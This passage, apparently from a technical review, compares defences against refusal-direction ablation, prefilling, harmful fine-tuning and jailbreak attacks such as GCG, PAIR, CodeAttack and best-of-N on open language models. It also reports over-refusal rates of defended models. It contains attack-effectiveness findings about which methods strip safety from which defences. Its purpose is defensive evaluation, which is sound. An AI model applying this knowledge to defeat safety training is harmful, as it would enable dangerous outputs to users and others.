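$$\text{composite} = (1 - \bar h)\times \min(c,\, d,\, 1 - o)\times \min\!\Big(1,\, \frac{m}{m_0}\Big)$$

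Here $\bar h$ is the average harm score over all attacks, $c$ the share of coherent answers, $d$ the share of direct answers and $o$ the over-refusal rate. The last factor compares the defended model's MMLU accuracy $m$ with the original's, $m_0$. Taking the minimum prevents a low refusal rate from offsetting incoherent answers.

The benchmark uses prefilling and four attacks that edit the weights: plain difference-in-means ablation, affine concept editing (ACE), self-organising-map ablation (SOM), which removes several directions, and Heretic. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show how the composite works:

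| | Undefended | ReFAT | INSEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, plain ablation | 0.801 | 0.734 | 0.052 |
| Harm, ACE | 0.576 | 0.769 | 0.056 |
| Harm, SOM | 0.197 | 0.604 | 0.076 |
| Harm, Heretic | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.171 |
| Harm, prefilling | 0.101 | 0.528 | 0.022 |
| Average harm | 0.504 | 0.696 | 0.075 |
| Coherent answers | 0.990 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Direct answers | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| 1 − over-refusal | 0.949 | 0.961 | 0.936 |
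| MMLU | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.783 |

For ReFAT, the safety factor is $1 - 0.696 = 0.304$. The lowest quality measure is 0.961 and MMLU is unchanged, so the composite is $0.304 \times 0.961 \approx 0.292$. The composite is $0.925 \times 0.936 \approx 0.865$ for INSEP and $0.496 \times 0.949 \approx 0.470$ for the undefended model. All three models answer ordinary questions well, so nearly all of the difference between their composites comes from harm.

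On Llama-3.2-1B, LAT had the lowest average harm, 0.003. But this model refused 87% of the harmless test prompts, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 0.467 to 0.309. Its composite is $0.997 \times 0.132 \times 0.309/0.467 \approx 0.087$, far below the undefended model's 0.376. AMRA's average harm of 0.007 on Gemma-2-2B is also misleading, because only 17% of that model's answers addressed the question.

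ART broke Llama-3.2-1B in a less obvious way. When asked how to write a controversial headline for a blog, the model replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant. It gave similar non-answers to 163 of 500 harmful prompts. It never produced a harmful answer when Brugere and colleagues asked it to continue or repeated the request, but a model that often responds this way to harmless questions is of little use.

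Truong's own evaluation of AMRA illustrates how a narrower test can miss such failures. AMRA raised a refusal score measured after ablation from 5.7 to 7.8 on Llama-3-8B and from −16.0 to −1.3 on Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's GSM8K accuracy fell from 56.2% to 33.6%, but Truong did not measure whether the answers were coherent or direct. The HarmBench results evidently come from models without ablation, since the undefended versions have an attack success rate of just 2%. These results therefore don't show how often an abliterated AMRA model gives harmful answers.

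Testers should measure the quality of the model's answers before an attack to see what ordinary users get, and again afterward to see whether the model withstood the attack or just lost its ability to answer.

### The INSEP benchmark

Brugere and colleagues ran the five attacks on seven defences and eight models from six families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each defence three times on each model. Besides the defences already mentioned, they included Booster, which targets harmful fine-tuning. The table gives averages over the models, with a second composite that replaces average harm with harm under the most effective attack:

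| Defence | Average harm | Composite, average harm | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| RR | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

AMRA has the second-lowest harm but the lowest composite score, because it damaged several models. LAT drops the most when only the worst attack counts. It nearly eliminated harm under ACE and prefilling (0.043 and 0.003), but plain ablation and Heretic produced harm scores of 0.436 and 0.506. An attacker can choose the attack, so the last column is the better guide to security, while the average indicates how widely a defence works.

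ReFAT does worse than no defense on average but better under the worst attack. It reduced average harm under Heretic from 0.820 to 0.704 and increased harm under every other attack. The largest change was on Phi-4, where harm under plain ablation rose from 0.097 to 0.819. Fine-tuning may have replaced a form of refusal that plain ablation could not find with one that it could. Labunets's account of repetitive openings may explain how.

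INSEP had the highest average composite score on all eight models, but its lead on Mistral-7B was small (0.629 versus 0.614 for ART). On Phi-4, INSEP raised over-refusal from about 10% to 22%.

### How far to trust the ranking

Brugere and colleagues rank their own method, INSEP, with the same kinds of tests they used to develop it. They chose its training data partly by comparing harm under the attack suite on Llama-3.2-1B, one of the benchmark's eight models. INSEP also trains on prefilled answers, which most of the other defences do not, but this advantage does not explain the ranking. Without the prefilling attack, INSEP still averages 0.789, with ART next at 0.540.

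The overlap in prompts is a more serious concern, because the attacks estimate refusal directions from AdvBench, BeaverTails, HarmBench and Alpaca, the same collections that supplied INSEP's training prompts. INSEP should do best on prompts like those it trained on. The CatQA test addresses this concern for plain ablation on one small model. Brugere and colleagues did not test attacks that optimise a direction on the defended model. RDO, an attack of this kind, weakened DeepRefusal the most in Coalson and Hong's tests.

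Most competing defences ran at their published settings, which did not always suit the models. LAT's listed settings perturb layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, but Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers. Poor settings may therefore have contributed to LAT's collapse on that model.

To see how much settings matter, Brugere and colleagues tried about 100 configurations of each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B. The best composite score rose from 0.459 to 0.763 for RR, from 0.416 to 0.743 for AMRA and from 0.607 to 0.730 for ART. These higher scores are the best of many single runs, so they probably overstate a typical run's score. Still, they are much closer to INSEP's default score of 0.864 than the scores in the main ranking are.

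The tuned RR model also shows how an average over attacks can hide a weakness to one of them. Its harm scores were at most 0.031 under four attacks but 0.824 under plain ablation. If the composite used the plain ablation score instead of the average, it would fall from 0.763 to about 0.16. The search scored configurations using only ACE and prefilling, so it did not directly penalize this weakness.

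None of the defences withstood harmful fine-tuning. After 100 steps on Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP's harm score was 0.717 and the undefended model's was 0.727. The other defences were also within 0.07 of the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues left this attack out of the ranking because it does not distinguish between defences. If a developer releases a model's weights, even the highest-ranked method does not stop an attacker who can do a short training run.

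The benchmark also omits DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment, the two ablation-based defences with the strongest published results. Its evidence on training against an ablated direction comes from ReFAT and ART, both of which Brugere and colleagues had to reimplement.

### Can other researchers reproduce ReFAT?

Yu and colleagues reported that ReFAT cut ASR under ablation from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B. In the INSEP benchmark, plain ablation produced a harm score of 0.720 on the original Mistral-7B-v0.3 and 0.588 after ReFAT. Harm scores and ASR are different measures, but the improvement in INSEP is clearly much smaller. Mistral is the closest comparison because the benchmark doesn't include Llama-3-8B or Gemma-7B, the other two models in the original tests.

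Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they found no official implementation and "could not reliably reproduce its reported results". They used DeepRefusal to represent this kind of defence. The DeepRefusal variant modelled on ReFAT also failed against ablation, although that experiment had its own problems.

ReFAT did worse than no defence on Qwen2.5-7B in the INSEP benchmark, but in Chen and colleagues' tests it reduced the average attack score on the same model from 29.4 to 8.9 out of 100. These results could both be correct, because Chen and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts, whereas the benchmark mostly tests weight edits. Chen and colleagues' results at least make it unlikely that every version of ReFAT fails.

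Brugere and colleagues kept many of the published settings, including the 0.5 ablation probability, the range of layers and the learning rate. But they trained on refusals from BeaverTails and harmless answers from Alpaca, which they list as their own choice. According to Coalson and Hong, the original used the 5,000 harmful prompts in the circuit-breaker dataset. BeaverTails also contains harmful answers, and its harmless answers are not all necessarily refusals, so the quality of the training data depends on how they selected the refusals.

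The prefilling results suggest that the fine-tuning itself was part of the problem. Prefilling does not use a refusal direction, but ReFAT raised harm under this attack from 0.101 to 0.528 on Qwen2.5-7B. Plain refusal training had a similar effect on Llama-2-7B in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, where ASR under prefilling rose from 30.1% to 64.5%. Brugere and colleagues do not report a control trained on the same data without ablation, so it is unknown how much the data contributed. When they added prefilled examples to ReFAT's training, harm fell to 0.199, still about twice the undefended level.

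Tuning raised the composite score of their version of ReFAT from 0.291 at the default settings to 0.398 at best, still below the undefended model's 0.503 in the same comparison. The search varied the probability and strength of ablation, the range of layers, the number of prompts used to estimate each direction and the size of the trained matrices. It did not vary the training data or learning rate, so it could not correct a poor choice of either.

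Different attacks may explain some of the remaining gap. As in the comparison with DeepRefusal, Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT with the layer-by-layer ablation used in its training, whereas the benchmark removes a single direction throughout the model. If ReFAT withstands only layer-by-layer ablation, the published results are accurate but support a narrower claim.

Official code and trained models would settle the matter most quickly. Without them, an independent group could train two versions of ReFAT, one that subtracts the difference in means and one that projects it out, on the original three models and data with several seeds. The group would also need a control fine-tuned on the same data without ablation. It could then attack every model with a separate direction for each layer, a single direction selected on the model before fine-tuning, a single direction selected on the defended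 model, and a direction found by RDO.

If ReFAT resisted only the separate directions, the defence would work, but only against the attack used in training. If it resisted all four on the original models but failed on Qwen2.5-7B, the choice of model would matter most. Similar results from ReFAT and the control would suggest that the effect comes from the data rather than the ablation. The experiment should also include DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment, which both have public code, so that conclusions about training against ablated directions do not depend on a reconstruction of one method.

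## Transfer to jailbreak prompts compared with gradient-based adversaries

Most attackers can only send text to a model, so training against an ablated refusal direction is useful mainly if it also stops jailbreak prompts, which work partly by suppressing the same direction. Training with gradient-based latent adversaries is the natural comparison because it has the same goal but requires no assumptions about how refusal works.

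### What counts as transfer

Transfer here means that training against altered activations also lowers the success rate of text-only attacks. (Security researchers also use the word for building an attack on one model and using it on another.) The right baseline is again a model trained on the same data without the adversary.

A text attack is a stronger test if the attacker adapts it to the defended model. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR each search for a prompt that works on one model. A prompt found on the original model may fail after fine-tuning simply because the weights have changed. Coalson and Hong ran new searches with all three methods on every defended model. They also used three attacks that do not adapt to the model, namely human-written templates, FlipAttack, and PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques.

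Yu and colleagues used standard implementations of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR but do not state whether they repeated the search on each defended model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* is also unclear about this for GCG, although its results hint at a new search. Plain refusal training raised GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 24% to 62%, which would be surprising if the suffixes had been optimized against the original model.

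Besides LAT, these papers test two other defences that use gradients to find attacks. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the token embeddings, before the first layer. R2D2 runs GCG during training and trains the model to refuse the resulting prompts.

### ReFAT against LAT, CAT and R2D2

Yu and colleagues tested their models on 400 harmful requests. The table gives the ASR for the two attacks that worked best on the original Llama-3-8B:

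| Model and attack | Original | Refusal training | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 19.4% | 16.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 22.7% | 19.9% | – | 16.6% |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 39.5% | 45.7% | – | 21.8% |
| Gemma-7B, GCG | 61.4% | 54.7% | – | 14.9% | – | 11.6% |
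| Gemma-7B, PAIR | 38.4% | 29.5% | – | 14.8% | – | 8.8% |

The refusal-training column is the control. On Llama-3-8B, refusal training barely changed the success rate of either attack, while ReFAT cut both rates by more than half. ReFAT also did much better than the control on the other two models. This is good evidence of transfer, although it did not extend to every attack. On Gemma, human-written templates succeeded 9.9% of the time after either kind of training.

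LAT did better than ReFAT by 4 percentage points against GCG, but ReFAT did better by 9 points against PAIR. With 400 requests, the standard error of the difference is roughly 2 points for GCG and 2.6 for PAIR, so the GCG gap could be chance, but the PAIR gap probably isn't. Over-refusal does not explain either gap, since the two models complied with nearly the same share of harmless XSTest prompts (98.0% for LAT and 97.6% for ReFAT).

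However, the training data could explain them. Yu and colleagues downloaded the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released instead of training their own. They trained CAT and R2D2 on ReFAT's data, so CAT is the cleaner comparison. ReFAT beat CAT in five of the six rows, most clearly against PAIR on Mistral.

Even in this comparison, the methods differ in their losses and tuning as well as their adversaries. ReFAT's loss only raises the probability of refusals, while CAT's and LAT's also lower the probability of harmful answers. Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT on a small set of attacks but kept the published settings for CAT and R2D2, after finding that small changes often made those methods much worse.

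LAT and ReFAT each did better on one of the two attacks, and other groups have struggled to reproduce ReFAT. The evidence therefore supports the claim that ReFAT roughly matches LAT more than the claim that it beats LAT. ReFAT would still need much less compute. The difference is largest with R2D2, which uses 2,566 forward passes per update compared with ReFAT's 1.5.

### DeepRefusal and requests disguised as code

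*Beyond Surface Alignment* compares DeepRefusal with LAT on Llama-3-8B using GCG and CodeAttack, which presents a harmful request as a programming task. The paper also reports results with DeepRefusal's two ingredients separated:

| Training of Llama-3-8B | GCG | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.0% | 87.1% |
| Plain refusal training | 62.0% | 58.8% |
| Harmful prefixes only | 50.0% | 46.7% |
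| Ablation only | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| DeepRefusal (both) | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| LAT | 2.0% | 49.2% |

DeepRefusal and LAT resist GCG about equally well. When Xie and colleagues repeated the attack with three random seeds, its average success rate was 3.0% against DeepRefusal and 2.0% against LAT, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. DeepRefusal resists CodeAttack far better than LAT does. The two models refused similar shares of harmless borderline prompts (29.0% and 28.5%), so this advantage does not come from DeepRefusal being more cautious.

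Ablation accounts for most of the protection against CodeAttack. Ablation alone lowered ASR from 58.8% to 5.2%, whereas prefixes alone lowered it only to 46.7%. Against GCG, ablation and prefixes each left ASR at 50.0% when used alone, and only the combination worked.

This may be because GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin with compliant words. In the prefilling tests, a model trained only with ablation usually continued a harmful answer after such a beginning. A model trained only on prefixes still relied on the refusal direction, which an adversarial suffix can suppress. But the LAT model resisted GCG while still depending on its refusal direction, with an ASR of 91.0% when Xie and colleagues ablated that direction. It never gave a harmful answer after a prefilled opening, which suggests that recovering from a compliant beginning matters more for resisting GCG.

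Results on CodeAttack vary greatly between models. On Gemma-7B, DeepRefusal lowered ASR to 0.0%, compared with 73.9% after plain refusal training. On Mistral-7B, it made almost no difference (73.5% compared with 77.5%). On Llama-2-7B, plain refusal training had already lowered ASR from 49.0% to 0.4%, which left little room for ablation to help. The comparison with LAT covers only Llama-3-8B, where the ablation worked well.

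Two models trained with ablation learned to withstand CodeAttack without learning to refuse when the refusal direction was missing. With the prefixes in place, CodeAttack's success on Llama-3-8B fell as the trainer ablated the direction more often, from 46.7% without ablation to 14.0% at $p = 0.1$ and 0.8% at $p = 0.3$. But the $p = 0.3$ model was still almost as vulnerable to ablation of a re-estimated refusal direction as a model trained without ablation. The variant that removed a separate direction at each layer also failed under ablation, yet CodeAttack's success rate against it was only 6.7%.

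This complicates the usual explanation, which is that training builds a second way to refuse and jailbreaks fail because they suppress only the original one. Disturbing the activations during training might help in a more general way, for example by discouraging the model from relying on small details of a prompt. But LAT also disturbs activations and did poorly on CodeAttack, so the kind of disturbance must matter too. Training a model with random directions removed would show how much of the benefit depends on choosing the refusal direction, but none of these three papers reports that control.

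### Five models and six attacks

Coalson and Hong ran the broadest comparison, on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They used 200 harmful requests, or 100 for GCG on the largest model. Averaged over all models and attacks, the attack success rate was 1.64% for fail-closed alignment, 2.08% for LAT, 3.25% for DeepRefusal and 4.53% for CAT. The original models averaged 28.4%, so training with either family of adversary transferred well to jailbreak prompts.

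Coalson and Hong used a bootstrap to test whether the differences could be due to chance, resampling the harmful requests with replacement 10,000 times and recomputing the averages each time. Fail-closed alignment was significantly better than DeepRefusal and CAT. Its lead over LAT was 0.44 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.89 and a p-value of 0.051 after correction for multiple comparisons. This result favors fail-closed alignment but is inconclusive. LAT had the lower average on two of the five models, Gemma-2-9B (3.2% against 4.6%) and Qwen2.5-14B (0.6% against 1.1%).

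The bootstrap covers only the choice of requests. It treats the models, the attacks and each training run as fixed, yet the choice of attacks matters a great deal. The following averages over the five models are calculated from the published results:

| Attack | Original | CAT | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 44.2% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 1.7% |
| AutoDAN | 38.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
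| PAIR | 23.9% | 17.7% | 9.3% | 10.9% | 2.3% |
| Human templates | 20.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| PAP | 4.2% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| FlipAttack | 39.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 5.0% |

Nearly all of fail-closed alignment's advantage over LAT comes from PAIR. Without PAIR, LAT would lead by 0.6% to 1.5%. Most of fail-closed alignment's losses come from FlipAttack on Gemma-2-9B, where its ASR was 21.5% and LAT's was zero. Without FlipAttack, fail-closed alignment would lead by 1.0% to 2.5%. The overall ranking therefore depends on which attacks the researchers included.

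An attacker would choose the attack that works best on a given model. The average of each model's worst result is 6.6% for fail-closed alignment, 9.3% for LAT, 12.2% for DeepRefusal and 17.7% for CAT. The methods stay in the same order, but all of them look considerably less safe.

PAIR often hides a request inside fiction. In one example, the fail-closed version of Llama-2-7B refused to write a fictional news report that could serve as disinformation, but all the other defended versions wrote it. Coalson and Hong suggest that learning several refusal directions broadens what a model treats as harmful. ReFAT also did best against PAIR in Yu and colleagues' tests, but DeepRefusal did slightly worse than LAT against it, so resistance to PAIR is not a general benefit of training with ablation.

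Repeated attempts narrow the differences further. Best-of-N jailbreaking keeps submitting randomly altered versions of a request, with shuffled letters and changed capitals, until one succeeds. Coalson and Hong allowed up to 7,200 versions per request:

| Model | Original | CAT | LAT | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 98% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 48% | 10% | 8% | 12% |

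Neither family of adversary does consistently better, though CAT did much worse than the others on Gemma. The attack success rate against LAT on Llama-2-7B rose from 9.6% after 1,200 versions of each request to 20% after 7,200. An attacker who keeps trying can therefore get harmful answers to many requests where a single attempt would fail.

### Prefixes, data and over-refusal

DeepRefusal trains on harmful prefixes, so its results do not measure ablation alone. Coalson and Hong's comparison includes prefix training without ablation, whose average ASR was 11.11%. That average hides a sharp split between models:

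| Model | Prefix training, ASR | DeepRefusal, ASR | Prefix training, XSTest compliance | DeepRefusal, XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2% | 1.9% | 30% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2% | 1.8% | 26% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6% | 2.5% | 40% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39.6% | 7.4% | 100% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 2.7% | 98% | 72% |

On three models, adding ablation lowered the average attack success rate by less than half a point. On the two Llama models, it achieved similar safety with far less over-refusal. On the last two models, DeepRefusal was much safer but also refused many more harmless prompts. The methods use separate training recipes, so differences in data may also contribute to these results. *Beyond Surface Alignment* used the same data for both methods and found that ablation made a large difference on Llama-3-8B.

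Over-refusal also affects the comparison with LAT. Averaged over XSTest and ordinary Alpaca instructions, fail-closed models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts and LAT models with 77.6%. Most of the difference comes from XSTest. The LAT version of Llama-2-7B complied with only 10% of XSTest prompts, compared with 72% for the original model and 46% for the fail-closed version. LAT's low ASR on that model may be largely due to a general tendency to refuse.

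Fail-closed models may stay helpful because of their training data and loss function rather than the ablation. The data includes 200 other XSTest prompts, and the models' compliance depended heavily on the loss term that preserves behaviour on harmless prompts. Training with a gradient-based adversary and the same data and loss term might produce an equally helpful model. DeepRefusal also trains on borderline prompts, so such data is evidently not enough by itself.

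A lower ASR can also come with a worse model overall. Coalson and Hong separately tested a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, on which DeepRefusal had an average ASR of 0.7% and fail-closed alignment had 1.9%. But DeepRefusal complied with 38% of XSTest prompts, while the fail-closed model complied with all of them. Coalson and Hong did not test a gradient-based defence on Granite-4.1-8B.

Fail-closed alignment also gains a small advantage because Coalson and Hong kept its best training round, chosen partly by how well the model resisted jailbreaks. They built these validation attacks on the original models, which limits overfitting, but they describe no similar selection for the competing defences. The selection may have added only a few tenths of a point, but fail-closed alignment leads LAT by only 0.44 points.

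On Gemma-2-2B, fail-closed alignment also did better than LAT's gradient search only when it kept the earlier directions ablated. When it removed only the latest direction, the average attack success rate over GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and human templates was roughly 6–8%, compared with 4.8% for LAT. However, LAT also refused more harmless prompts.

### What LAT does to the refusal direction

LAT can succeed against text attacks and still leave the refusal direction vulnerable. In Yu and colleagues' tests, removing that direction from the LAT version of Llama-3-8B produced an ASR of 45.0%, not far below the original model's 53.3%.

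Abbas and Petrova examined how LAT changes the representation of refusal in Llama 2 7B. They compared the original chat model with one trained by LAT at layer 4 and another trained against perturbed embeddings. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they subtracted the harmless prompt's layer 14 activation at the last token from the harmful prompt's. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of these differences as possible.

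For example, suppose two pairs give the differences $(4, 1)$ and $(4, -1)$. Their squared components add up to 32 along the first direction and 2 along the second, so the first direction accounts for $32/34$, or 94%, of the total. Removing it would erase almost all of the difference between the harmful and harmless prompts.

In the LAT model, the first direction accounted for about 54% and the second for about 20%. The shares were 49% and 5% in the original model, and 44% and 5% after embedding training. LAT's perturbations seem to have concentrated refusal in two directions, although Abbas and Petrova had expected them to disperse it.

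They then computed a difference in means on each model and tested the vectors across models. The table gives the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused after ablation, so higher figures are safer:

| Model under attack | Vector from the original | Vector from the LAT model | Vector from the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding training | 24.0% | 13.7% | 38.1% |
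| LAT | 25.8% | 16.9% | 16.9% |

For each vector, the LAT model refused slightly more often than the other two. But LAT also produced the most damaging vector, which worked better on the original model than the original's own vector did. An attacker who computes a fresh direction on the LAT model gets this stronger vector. Abbas and Petrova conclude that LAT is more vulnerable than the original to its own vector, but the confidence intervals for the two refusal rates, 16.9% and 20.4%, overlap. The advantage of embedding training, at 38.1%, is much clearer.

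If the shares refer to squared singular values, the stable rank introduced earlier is 1 divided by the first share, or about 1.9 for the LAT model, 2.0 for the original and 2.3 for the embedding-trained model. The embedding-trained model had the most dispersed differences and was the hardest to attack with its own vector, as Labunets's account would predict. With only three models, this could be a coincidence.

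LAT's limit on perturbation size may explain why a free search can leave the direction exposed to ablation. In the two-dimensional example, harmful prompts average $(5, 2)$ and harmless ones $(1, 2)$. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 3. An adversary that can move an activation by at most 3 pushes $(5, 2)$ to $(2, 2)$ and stops the refusal. Training can fix this by moving the harmful average to $(8, 2)$, because the same push then leaves it at $(5, 2)$, where the model still refuses. Ablation resets the first coordinate to 1 however large it was, so a model trained against ablation cannot preserve refusal by making the same signal stronger.

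This mechanism is a conjecture. It fits the larger first direction, but Abbas and Petrova's plots suggest that LAT made harmful and harmless activations harder to tell apart, which does not fit a simple widening of the gap. The training also differs from the attack in a more basic way. LAT perturbs the prompt's positions at one or a few layers, so later layers can correct the perturbation, while the ablation attack acts at every layer and position.

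Abbas and Petrova used the untargeted form of LAT on one model and tested no jailbreak prompts. Yu and colleagues tested a different model, trained to resist specific harmful answers, so the same explanation may not apply to their 45.0%. LAT also does not always leave this weakness. In Coalson and Hong's tests, difference-in-means ablation had an ASR of 51.5% against the LAT version of Llama-3-8B but 0.0% against that of Gemma-2-9B.

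### Free latent search against ablation-trained models

Researchers have tested search-trained models by removing the refusal direction. None of the papers compared here reports the reverse test, which would freeze the weights of a model trained with ablation and let a gradient search perturb its activations freely. If ablation approximates the worst perturbation, as Yu and colleagues claim, a model trained with it should also be hard to break by gradient search.

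The nearest evidence comes from Coalson and Hong's attacks with RDO, which also searches by gradient. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 23.5% against LAT, compared with 17.0% against fail-closed alignment and 37.5% against DeepRefusal. On Gemma-2-2B, it was higher against LAT (37.0%) than against DeepRefusal (22.0%). RDO finds one direction for all prompts and can only delete it, whereas LAT's adversary can use a different perturbation for each prompt and push in any direction, so it might find failures that RDO misses.

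A useful test would vary the limit on perturbation size, because every model fails if the perturbation is large enough. For each request, researchers could record the smallest perturbation that produces a harmful answer, measured relative to the typical length of the model's activations. Otherwise, a model could appear more robust just because training had enlarged its activations. A judge should also read the full answers, since a search can force a few target words without making the model give useful instructions.

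LAT models would have an advantage in this test because they train against the same kind of search. It would be more informative to compare an ablation-trained model with a control trained on the same data without ablation. If both failed at about the same perturbation size, ablation training would have protected the model only against removal of the refusal direction and any text attacks it happens to stop.

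## What targeting misses when the mechanism is unknown

Ablation training teaches a model to stay safe when it loses a direction that researchers have already found. A jailbreak can act on other parts of the computation, and for some failures, such as a backdoor with a secret trigger, nobody has a direction to ablate.

### What training on a chosen set guarantees

The min-max formulation showed that training against a set $S$ of perturbations gives no guarantee about attacks outside $S$. Let $\ell(\delta)$ be the model's loss on its refusal under perturbation $\delta$. Ideal training ensures $\ell(\delta) \le \tau$ for every $\delta$ in $S$, where $\tau$ is some small number.

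A guarantee outside $S$ needs another assumption. Suppose the loss changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance between perturbations. Then any perturbation $\delta'$ satisfies

$$\ell(\delta') \;\le\; \tau + K\,\mathrm{dist}(\delta', S)$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, $K = 0.5$ and a distance of 2, the bound is 1.1. The probability of refusal is at least 90% inside $S$ but could be as low as 33% at $\delta'$. Training harder inside $S$ barely helps, because even $\tau = 0$ gives a bound of 1.0, which allows a probability as low as 37%. For a large language model, $K$ is unknown and may be large enough to make the bound useless.

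A small example shows when robustness spreads anyway. Suppose harmful prompts have the activation $(4, 4)$ and harmless ones $(0, 0)$, and the model refuses when the first coordinate is above 2. The trainer ablates that coordinate, which turns harmful prompts into $(0, 4)$, and teaches the model to refuse them with or without the ablation. The model could learn rule A, which refuses when the second coordinate is above 2, or rule B, which refuses when the two coordinates add up to more than 2. Both rules fit all the training examples.

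| Change to a harmful prompt | Result | Before training | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-4, 0)$, the ablation | $(0, 4)$ | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| $(-4, -1)$ | $(0, 3)$ | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| $(-4, -3)$ | $(0, 1)$ | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| $(0, -4)$ | $(4, 0)$ | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |

The protection extends to $(-4, -1)$, which acts mostly along the ablated direction, but not to $(-4, -3)$, although that change has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the ablation. In general, if training makes refusal independent of the component along $\hat r$, an attack that shifts the activation by $s\hat r + u$ works exactly as well as $u$ alone. The cosines that Yu and colleagues measured between jailbreaks and the refusal direction are therefore not enough to predict how well ablation training will protect a model. Researchers would also have to apply the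 remainder $u$ to the trained model and see whether it still refuses.

Training can also open a new weakness. In the last row, the model under rule A answers a request that it would have refused before. Casper and colleagues trained an image classifier against small changes to the pixels and tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. Most of the resulting checkpoints were more vulnerable to these attacks than the original classifier.

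### Other languages and colloquial English

Yu and colleagues print two of the harmful answers that GCG could still elicit from the ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B. In one, the model apologises in Italian and then supplies the attack code. In the other, it explains in slangy English how to exploit a flaw in a web server.

These examples show that such failures exist, but not how common they are. It is also unclear how the researchers produced them, because the table's caption describes GCG but a column heading describes ablating the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues conjecture that the suffixes move the model into a linguistic setting unlike the Alpaca instructions they used to estimate their refusal direction. They propose estimating the direction from more varied prompts, but did not test this.

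DeepRefusal's results count against the idea that ablation training fails whenever the language changes. Xie and colleagues took 440 harmful requests in each of five languages (French, Chinese, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam) and added no data in these languages to the training. The table gives the range of ASR across the five:

| Model | Original | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20.2–29.3% | 0.2–0.7% |
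| Llama-2-7B | 4.1–20.7% | 0.0–5.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.9–57.3% | 3.2–5.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 12.1–24.6% | 0.7–3.9% |

The comparison has no control with plain refusal training, so the extra refusal data may account for much of the improvement. The test is also easier than the one ReFAT failed, because translating a request changes only its language, while a GCG suffix is found by searching for whatever makes the model comply.

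### Code requests and Mistral's refusal direction

*Beyond Surface Alignment* does not explain why CodeAttack still succeeded on 73.5% of requests to the DeepRefusal version of Mistral-7B. The training did protect Mistral against other attacks:

| Training of Mistral-7B | CodeAttack | GCG | Human templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 86.5% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Plain refusal training | 77.5% | 78.0% | 17.7% |
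| Harmful prefixes only | 92.5% | 40.0% | 10.1% |
| DeepRefusal | 73.5% | 8.0% | 1.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 15.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

One possible explanation is that the trainer had a poor direction to attack in Mistral. The original model answered 36.7% of plain harmful requests harmfully, compared with at most 4.2% for the other three models. If a model often complies with harmful requests, the difference in means may reflect the topic of a request more than the decision to refuse. For Mistral, the transfer attack uses a direction from a version that had already been trained to refuse, which suggests that the original model did not yield a good one. The paper does not specify whether DeepRefusal's training used the same direction.

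The evidence on the quality of that direction is mixed. Ablating it in the refusal-trained Mistral produced an ASR of only 35.3%, compared with 73.3–83.5% in the other three refusal-trained models, where the ablated direction was computed on the model itself. Mistral's refusals therefore seem to depend less on the chosen direction. But ablating it in the original Mistral raised ASR from 36.7% to 94.8%, so it clearly affects refusal there. Adding ablation to prefix training also lowered GCG's success rate from 40.0% to 8.0%, which an irrelevant direction would be unlikely to do.

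The ReFAT results don't further support the idea. The Mistral model that Yu and colleagues used also refused little at first. After ReFAT, AutoDAN still succeeded 28.5% of the time on Mistral, compared with 0.9% on Llama-3-8B and 6.5% on Gemma-7B. But AutoDAN's success rate before ReFAT was also much higher on Mistral, at 77.4%. In relative terms, ReFAT reduced the success rate by 63% on Mistral, 59% on Llama and 50% on Gemma.

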